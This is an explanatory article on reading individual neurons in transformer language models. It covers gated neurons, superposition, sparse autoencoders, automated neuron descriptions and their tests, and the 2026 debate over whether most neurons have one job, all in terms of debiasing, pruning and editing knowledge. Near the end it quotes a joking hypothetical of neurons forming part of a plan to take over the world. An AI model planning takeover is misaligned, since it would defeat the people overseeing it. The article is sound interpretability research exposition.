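# Reading neurons in language models to find bias, prune models and locate knowledge: the aims and how far they have been met

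## What a neuron is and why researchers want to read it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose its design and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to predict. Training sets the billions of numerical weights that encode those rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a trained network's weights and the values they produce to work out what computation it performs. Some of its researchers study individual neurons, and they give three practical reasons for doing so: to find and remove social biases, to cut parts a model does not need, and to find where a model stores a fact, a language or a subject so that someone can change or delete it.

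### How a neuron acts on the residual stream

The language models in wide use are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network) processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, so that after block $i$

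$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention layer and $m^{(i)}$ the output of the MLP layer. This running sum is the residual stream, a notion that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last block, one more matrix turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

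Since every layer only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus all the layers' contributions, and researchers can ask how much of a prediction came from any one of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the additive structure critical for this work in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability. But later layers take earlier contributions as input, so a contribution also has indirect effects that the sum alone does not show.

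A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer. In the older design it has two weight vectors, an input vector $k$ and an output vector $v$. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, for a token with residual-stream vector $x$ the neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a multiple of its output vector:

$$s = \sigma(k \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = s\,v$$

The function $\sigma$ was typically ReLU or a smoother variant. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so a ReLU neuron adds either nothing or a positive multiple of $v$.

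Current models mostly use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The neuron now has two input vectors. One gives a gate value, the other an "up" value (engineers call the matrices that hold these vectors the gate projection and the up projection, and the matrix of output vectors the down projection):

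$$s = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = s\,w_{\text{out}}$$

SiLU, also known as Swish, is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. It is close to $g$ for large positive $g$ and close to zero for large negative $g$. Google's Gemma models use a close variant, GeGLU, which replaces SiLU with a slightly different curve.

A small example shows what changes. Suppose the residual stream has only three entries, and a neuron has gate vector (1, 1, 0), up vector (0, 1, −1) and output vector (0.1, 0, −0.2). For a token with $x$ = (2, 1, −1) the gate value is 2 + 1 = 3 and the up value is 1 + 1 = 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.72, and the neuron adds 5.72 × (0.1, 0, −0.2) to the stream. Here is the same neuron on three tokens:

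| Token's vector | Gate value | SiLU(gate) | Up value | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | (0.57, 0, −1.14) |
| (3, 0, 2) | 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | (−0.57, 0, 1.14) |
| (−4, 1, −1) | −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 | (−0.03, 0, 0.06) |

The neuron always writes the same output vector, scaled by a multiplier that changes from token to token. On the second token the gate is as open as on the first, but the up value has the opposite sign, so the neuron subtracts exactly what it added before. On the third the gate is almost shut and lets through only a small amount, with the sign reversed. A gated neuron thus has a positive and a negative pole, and can push the residual stream in either direction along one line. The texts with the highest activations show only half of this behaviour.

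Whether a neuron's activation on a given input is positive or negative is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. So a statement such as "neuron 870 is active on female names" is incomplete without the sign of the activation and a description of what the output vector does when the activation has that sign.

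Older work uses the word "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), the standard survey of that literature, applies it to any single dimension of any component's output, so a whole layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google, has 768 neurons. The choice of definition affects results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they counted MLP activations before the down projection than when they counted entries of the MLP layer's output. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, which makes individual neurons distinct in a way that individual entries of the output vector are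 not. Results on "neurons" in the looser sense may not carry over to hidden units.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, not just one as researchers might hope. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

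Superposition is a hypothesis about why one neuron can respond to several concepts. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if A is the pattern (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles in a plane. The second neuron is then positive for B and negative for C. When only A is present, a later layer that measures the match with each arrow gets 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a ReLU removes the negative values. When A and B occur together, the layer gets only 0.5 for each, so the scheme works as long as concepts seldom coincide. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements when the useful concepts are rare in the data.

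Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is only one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive patterns, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires on one pattern, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the error drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that fires on two patterns, even without superposition.

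A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few active units, called features, out of a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and a penalty during training keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Bricken and colleagues decomposed an MLP layer with 512 neurons, focusing on a version with 4,096 features. The decomposition is approximate, so the features leave part of the real model unexplained. Researchers disagree about whether this decomposition is necessary, since Arora and colleagues find that neurons are as compact a basis as SAE features.

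### From explainable AI to single neurons

Explainable AI is an older and wider field than mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as every attempt to uncover how AI systems reason and behave, and includes mechanistic interpretability as an approach applied after training and specific to one model. The best-known explainable AI methods, LIME and SHAP, treat the model as a black box and score the parts of an input by their influence on one prediction. For example, they can score the words in a review by how much each one led a classifier to call it negative. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these older methods, which aim to explain why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic ones, which aim to explain how it solves a whole class of problems.

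People who study language processing have been examining single neurons since at least 2015, when Karpathy and colleagues found units in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks and line lengths. The term "mechanistic interpretability" came later. According to Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, researchers coined it to set the field apart from methods that look only at inputs and outputs. The review compares the field's goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount how some of the earlier researchers accused the newcomers in mechanistic interpretability of rediscovering known methods. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues comes from the earlier tradition, which is one reason its vocabulary differs from that of later papers.

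### The three aims as their proponents state them

Sajjad and colleagues list several benefits of neuron analysis, including controlling bias by identifying the neurons relevant to a prediction and shrinking models by removing less useful neurons. Their section on applications adds updating and erasing facts. Five years later, the survey by Zhang and colleagues groups much the same uses under alignment, efficiency and capability.

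Researchers want to read neurons to find bias because testing a model from outside can miss it. Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) note in *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* that biases in AI systems commonly come to light only years after deployment. One of their examples is mortgage software that was 40 to 80 per cent more likely to turn down applicants of colour than white applicants. More testing helps, but it cannot cover every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, has about 459,000 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 blocks. If a few of them carried a bias, an engineer could find them once and switch them off for every prompt.

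That argument is weakened by the fact that researchers usually learn what a neuron does by watching it on sample texts, which are as incomplete as any test set, even though the neuron's weights are the same for every input. The early evidence was also indirect. Sajjad and colleagues base the proposal on experiments such as one by Bau and colleagues (2019), who found "switch" neurons in translation models that were positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. Bau and colleagues changed the tense of translations by setting neurons' values, and did the same with grammatical gender and number. The survey extrapolates from this work to removing prejudice about race or gender, which it presents as a possible use and not as a result.

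Pruning aims to remove units that do nothing useful but still use memory and computing time. The survey's main support for it is a study by Dalvi and colleagues (2020), who judged 85 per cent of the neurons in the pre-trained models they examined redundant, and who kept more than 97 per cent of performance on several tasks with under 10 per cent of the neurons. However, they used neurons, in the looser sense, as inputs to a separate small classifier for one task at a time. Pruning a model that must still write text about anything is harder. They also used "redundant" to mean that a neuron's activity closely followed another's, not that the neuron did nothing, so only one of two duplicates can be removed.

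Researchers hope to find that a model stores each fact, language or subject in a small number of neurons. A developer could then correct an outdated fact, or remove a dangerous subject, by changing those neurons instead of retraining the model. Dai and colleagues (2021) proposed that the MLP layers store facts, traced particular facts to particular neurons, and altered those neurons to update or erase what the model had learned. How concentrated knowledge is seems to depend on its type. In translation models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that closed categories, such as articles and the months of the year, were concentrated in few neurons, while open categories, such as nouns, were spread over many.

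### What each aim requires

All three aims require finding the relevant neurons, which is difficult because neurons work in groups and the number of possible groups is enormous. Even counting only pairs, 459,000 neurons form about 10¹¹ combinations. Sajjad and colleagues note that an exhaustive search for the group behind a concept is computationally intractable, so every method in use takes a shortcut, and different shortcuts can return different neurons for the same concept.

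After finding some neurons, a researcher has to show what they do, either by describing them accurately or by measuring their causal effect. Bricken and colleagues say a good description should cover both when a unit is active and what effects it has downstream, and the two should agree. Activity alone is poor evidence of influence because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a later layer may cancel what a highly active unit adds. Researchers can instead intervene on the neurons and measure what changes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two tests of this kind. A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if ablating it (replacing its activations, for example with zero) substantially changes the model's next-token probabilities. It is sufficient if those probabilities stay largely the same when the other MLP neurons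 in the same layers are ablated. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, passed the sufficiency test across six layers.

The aims require different kinds of evidence. Pruning a neuron requires no description of what it does, only evidence that removing it changes almost nothing. Editing a fact or suppressing a biased answer requires a measured effect on the model's output. Claiming that a model will not discriminate on untested inputs requires much more, namely a description accurate enough to predict its behaviour on them. Sajjad and colleagues complained that most studies of their day skipped the causal test, which debiasing and pruning depend on.

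An effect on the target behaviour is still not enough, because damage to the whole model would also produce one. Selectivity is how much more an intervention changes the target behaviour than everything else. Suppose that ablating a hundred neurons cuts stereotyped completions by 30 per cent and also cuts correct answers to unrelated questions by 28 per cent. The neurons matter to the model, but the result gives little reason to think that they carry the stereotype. Polysemantic neurons make such side effects likely. In the three-concept example above, setting the second neuron to zero to delete B leaves B and C with the same pattern (−0.5, 0), so the edit destroys C as well. Older papers may use the word differently. The "concept selectivity" in the survey by Sajjad and colleagues is the difference between a neuron's average activation on sentences with a concept and on sentences without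 it. This measures what the neuron responds to, and a neuron can score highly even if removing it changes nothing, or changes much besides the concept.

The remaining requirement is transfer, meaning that neurons found on one dataset or in one context should have the same effect in another. Researchers often use contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in the attribute under study, because they isolate that attribute. But the text in these pairs is narrow. For their main experiments, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of template sentences and tested them on 40 more from the same templates. They observe that real text is messier, and that for many behaviours nobody knows how to write the pairs. Neurons that shift a model's guess about a nurse's gender in a template may have no effect when the same model summarises a job application. Similarly, a fact does not count as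 edited if the old answer returns when a user rephrases the question. Pruning has the same problem, since a neuron that matters only for Korean legal documents will appear inactive on any sample of English news.

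## How far a single neuron can be read

A researcher needs a description of a neuron to predict what it will do on untested text, but there are too many neurons for people to describe by hand. At five minutes each, describing the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take one person about nineteen working years. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions, but it is hard to tell an accurate description from one that only sounds right.

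### Explain, simulate, score

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights released in 2019. In the "explain" step, GPT-4 receives passages on which the neuron was most active, with the activation beside each token, and writes a short phrase such as "days of the week". In the "simulate" step, GPT-4 receives only that phrase and some passages, and estimates how active a neuron fitting the phrase would be on each token. In the "score" step, a program compares these estimates with the neuron's true activations.

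The score is a correlation coefficient. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the estimate, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2 \; \sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}$$

Suppose the phrase is "days of the week" and the passage has five tokens. The true activations average 3 and the estimates average 4:

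| Token | True activation | Estimate | True minus average | Estimate minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lunch | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| on | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| Monday | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| or | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| Friday | 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The products add up to 80. The squared differences add up to 62 for the true activations and 120 for the estimates, so the score is 80/√(62 × 120), or about 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The phrase doesn't reflect that the neuron is only about half as active on Friday as on Monday, but this lowers the score only slightly.

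The square of the score is the share of the variation in the true activations that the estimates account for, after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 means they account for 64 per cent of the variation, and a score of about 0.71 means they account for half.

Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, more than 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI said that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. The method also did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and when more capable models wrote them, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. The models that write descriptions today are far stronger than GPT-4 was, but researchers still use the 2023 results as a baseline for newer ones.

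### Testing the best descriptions

A high score shows that a phrase fits the passages used for scoring. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the phrases also fit other text. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent of the total, scored at least 0.8, and they drew 300 of these at random.

For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. Precision is the share of these sentences on which the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron was active. Recall is the share of these strings that the description covered. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so on average a neuron was inactive on about a third of the sentences written to fit its description, and the description missed half of the strings on which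 the neuron was active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The descriptions scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, while phrases paired with neurons at random scored zero. But within this group, the OpenAI score did not predict quality, since its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1.

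Huang and colleagues explain how a false description can get a high score. The program computes the score on ten passages, five that contain the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001", the error lowers the score only when "2001" occurs in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about one in two hundred, so a description that is wrong on half of what it covers will almost always score perfectly.

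Huang and colleagues may have been too strict, because they counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. Under that rule, a neuron with an activation of 9 on the names of weekdays and 0.2 on scattered other tokens gets poor recall, even though the weak activations may have almost no effect. Most of the later disagreement about readable neurons is about how to treat such weak activations.

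Their causal test does not depend on that choice. It uses activation patching, in which a researcher copies a neuron's activation from one input into the run on another. Suppose a neuron is described as representing years. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered 27 per cent of all the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

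Huang and colleagues patched neurons in groups of increasing size, ranked by how well the concept described them, as scored by OpenAI's 2023 method. On most tasks this ranking did no better than choosing neurons at random, so it would have been little help in deciding which weights to edit. Only the neurons described as numerical did somewhat better. A much simpler ranking, by how closely a neuron's activation followed the relevant tokens in the test sentences, beat both by a wide margin. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by that ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. That was still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

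Vague wording in the descriptions was also part of the problem. More than 30 per cent of them contained "related to". If a description reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether an activation on "lasagne" counts for or against it.

### What a neuron writes

The 2023 method described the text on which a neuron is active, but not what the activation does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The method would give it the same description and score in either case.

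The rest of the information is in the output vector, and researchers can read part of it directly. They multiply the vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, to see which tokens' scores rise and which fall. The neuron from the example in the previous section has output vector (0.1, 0, −0.2). If the matrix has the row (1, 0, −1) for "The" and (−1, 0, 1) for "the", then at an activation of 5.72 the neuron raises the score of "The" by 1.72 and lowers the score of "the" by as much, which multiplies the odds of "The" over "the" by about 31. At −5.72 it does the reverse. A list of the tokens a neuron promotes therefore needs to include the sign of the activation, as does a list of the texts that activate it.

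This works only for a neuron's direct effect on the next token. The output of a sentence counter would look like noise in such a list, because later neurons use the count. To find out what the counter does, a researcher has to trace its output into those neurons, one step at a time. Much of the 2026 work on neurons consists of such tracing, which the 2023 descriptions did not include.

### Neurons and SAE features as units

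Many researchers concluded from results like these that neurons were the wrong thing to read, and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The comparison that persuaded them most came from Bricken and colleagues, who studied a model with a single layer. Human raters gave each unit a score out of 14 for how confidently and consistently they could interpret it. The median neuron scored 0 and the median SAE feature scored 12.

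But a unit can be easy to describe without being good for explaining behaviour. Units are better for explaining behaviour when fewer of them are needed, and Arora and colleagues tested neurons by this standard in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should favour "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs. Then they chose a set of neurons, called a circuit, and replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average over many inputs. Finally, they measured the gap again.

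Researchers judge the circuit by its faithfulness and its completeness. Suppose the gap is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the gap is 4.6 when only the neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. To measure completeness, the researchers set only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the gap then falls to 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second test matters because a circuit can be enough to produce a behaviour even when the rest of the model can produce it too.

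About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to perfect on both measures, counting one neuron at two token positions as two. Neuron circuits were about the same size as circuits of SAE features, but only when the researchers chose the units with a newer attribution method called RelP. With integrated gradients, the usual method, neurons did somewhat worse than features. RelP replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one fixed at its value for the given input, and it needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. So part of the old case against neurons probably came from faults in the methods for finding the important ones.

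Arora and colleagues also give reasons to prefer neurons when neuron and feature circuits are equally small. SAE features reproduce the model's activations only approximately, so a circuit of features has to include an error term that nobody can interpret. Features are also prone to splitting, where a larger SAE divides a concept into several narrower ones, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. Researchers must also train SAEs for every model and for each stage of training they want to study.

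Arora and colleagues' evidence is strongest for grammar. They also traced a task in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. Neither task resembles stereotyping. They also mainly measured how compact the circuits were, and finding a circuit of 100 neurons doesn't show that a person could describe what each one does.

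### One main job

The strongest claim for readability came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had earlier started OpenAI's project on automated descriptions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that the standard examples of polysemantic neurons were misread.

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote used it as a textbook example. Cammarata now thinks the common element is a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black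 Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October made clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that the neuron detects only V shapes.

Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, but these neurons did not mix unrelated concepts more. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. This rose to 99 to 100 per cent after changes to the architecture that researchers had devised to help deep layers learn, with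 the same network size and training data.

The evidence for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, with up to trillions of parameters.

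On this account, most of what still looks polysemantic results from a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new responses during training that build on its existing ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another, in a frontier model, was mostly active on "pr" but also on strings of Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. When decoded, the strings turned out to contain words with "pr". Someone who saw only the activating texts would have called both neurons arbitrary mixtures.

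### Descriptions that predict

An explanation devised after seeing the examples may fit them too easily, so the better test is whether it predicts something new. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Tigges and Kowal also work at Goodfire, and Cammarata is one of their co-authors.

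To test how much of a neuron's activity matters, they first ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each run of the model. The model's loss, the average error in its next-token predictions, rose by 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest positive and negative activations, those above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that holds generally, a description of a neuron can leave out the weak activations and lose little, and the recall that Huang and colleagues measured is too strict a standard.

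However, a small rise in average loss can hide a large rise on a few tokens. Suppose the model's loss is 2 units per token (in natural logarithms). A rise of 2.9 per cent then adds 0.058, which nobody would notice if it were spread evenly. If it all fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 330 times less probability. A rare behaviour, which is often what an auditor of bias is looking for, could therefore depend on weak activations without changing the average much.

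Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped a neuron's activations into "modes" by the role they play in the computation. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that carried nearly all the causal effect, and neurons with more than one mode had only a few. This method tests whether the model uses a neuron's activations in the same way, rather than whether the activating texts look alike, which makes up for part of what the 2023 descriptions left out. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are still genuinely polysemantic, and one of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

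AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in different ways:

| Test | What a model had to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, against random text | 95 per cent correct |
| Simulation | Estimate the activation on each token, where activations are strong | Recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
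| Written inputs | Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95 per cent figure is the least informative of these, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. A judge who had only the phrase "American states" could pass the test for a neuron that responds to Colorado alone, since few random passages mention any state. The description would be broader than the neuron, which is the error Huang and colleagues caught with "Thursday".

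Simulation is a harder test and a causal one. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the test measures how much of that harm the estimated activations undo. A figure of 73 per cent means that the descriptions capture most of what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions when it is strongly active. The 2023 score did not measure this, because it compared activations without putting the estimates back into the model.

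Writing inputs that activate a neuron more strongly than any example in a very large corpus is good evidence that a description has found what the neuron responds to most. A summary of the examples the agents had seen would not easily lead to such inputs. But this is evidence only about the strongest trigger, since text about Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than any corpus example without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

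### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are different measurements

Cammarata compares the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B with the roughly 1.7 per cent of neurons that the 2023 project found interpretable "by our most generous measure". The two figures do not describe progress on one scale, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *I Can See Everything*, but news reports repeated them as if they did.

The lower figure very probably comes from the correlation scores. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, which is 1.7 per cent. (The 1,700 neurons with scores of 0.8 or more are a smaller group that met a stricter threshold.) So the two percentages differ in nearly everything:

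| | 1.7 per cent | About 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the reading | 2023 | 2026 |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit counted | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| What a unit needed to qualify | A short phrase that let GPT-4 account for over half of the variation in activation | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The standard in the last row changed most. The older standard is numerical, and a neuron with a clear function can fail it because GPT-4 chose the wrong phrase or because the neuron's activation varies for reasons the phrase does not mention. The newer standard relies on judging whether things are related, so a neuron can pass it even when no short phrase would predict its activations well.

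Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the share that is clean. A gated neuron that is positive on Colorado and negative on legal disclaimers has two clean poles, but it responds to two unrelated things. If 90 per cent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have two clean poles.

One comparison holds the model fixed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference from 1.7 per cent. Better tools and a looser standard both contributed, but the published numbers are not enough to separate their effects. That would require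 writing new descriptions for GPT-2 XL with a 2026 model and scoring them by the 2023 rule.

### How loosely "one job" can be read

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

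Someone who knows how the "iy" neuron developed can see why it also responds to "do it yourself", but someone who has only the description "the letters iy" would not predict that it does. An engineer who ablated the neuron to suppress "iy" would also affect "do it yourself", even if they knew why the two share a neuron. Whether the neuron has one function or two matters little to the engineer, who needs to know everything the edit will affect.

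Cammarata would accept part of this. In a footnote to the essay, Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on what the observer counts as one thing and how weak an activation they include. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and more weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. It is a Titanic neuron if only strong activations count, but it covers something like the age of steamships if weak ones are included. Looking only at strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97 per cent of neurons in the sets examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small.

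Choosing the threshold is also difficult. If a neuron responds to something that occurs on one token in a thousand, the top 3 per cent of its activations will consist mostly of weak, unrelated ones. If it responds to something that occurs on one token in five, the top 3 per cent will leave out most of the relevant activations. A threshold set at a fraction of the neuron's strongest activation avoids this, but a single outlier can then determine the threshold. Cammarata argues against applying any single rule to all neurons. That is reasonable for someone exploring a network, but it makes the percentages hard for others to reproduce.

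Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had one job by a strict definition. As Hindustan Times reports it, understanding some of what a neuron does does not guarantee a complete picture. In a joking example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neurons act in combination, and even a full list of what each one does on its own would leave out the combinations.

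*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes two harsher critics at second hand. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author with Huang of the 2023 test, considers the essay little better than a hunch and thinks it leaves the basic problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top-tier models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are so far apart that they can hardly be estimates of the same quantity. Cammarata is counting poles with a recognisable job, and a person could recognise all of them and still be unable to say how the model arrives at an answer.

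The charge of relying on a hunch fits the essay better than it fits Tigges and colleagues, whose tests could have failed. But both pieces come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and benefits from a finding that networks are readable with the right tools. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell the technology to several AI developers, and the company will send researchers to work inside OpenAI. Goodfire's financial interest is no reason to disbelieve the results, but it makes replication by people elsewhere more valuable. Arora and colleagues, whose work came from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford, provide some independent support for the compactness of neurons, but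 not for the claim that each neuron has one job.

### What a readable neuron is worth to each aim

Judging by the 2026 evidence, a researcher who looks at a strongly active neuron in a modern model can probably say what it responds to, and often what it is for. That was not true of most neurons in 2023, at least with the tools of the time. For finding bias, pruning models and locating knowledge, though, how much a neuron contributes to the behaviour matters as much as a description of the neuron.

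If a hundred neurons contribute equally to a model's preference for one word over another, ablating one of them does almost nothing, even though it is a genuine cause of the preference and may have a perfectly accurate description. Arora and colleagues found about that many neurons for verb agreement. If the gap between the two words' scores is 4, the preferred word is about 55 times as likely as the other. Ablating one neuron reduces the gap to 3.96 and the ratio to about 52. Huang and colleagues similarly found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that changed an answer. Real contributions are unequal, so some neurons will matter more than in this example. Researchers have to measure how many do, and whether the other neurons make up for the loss, in each case.

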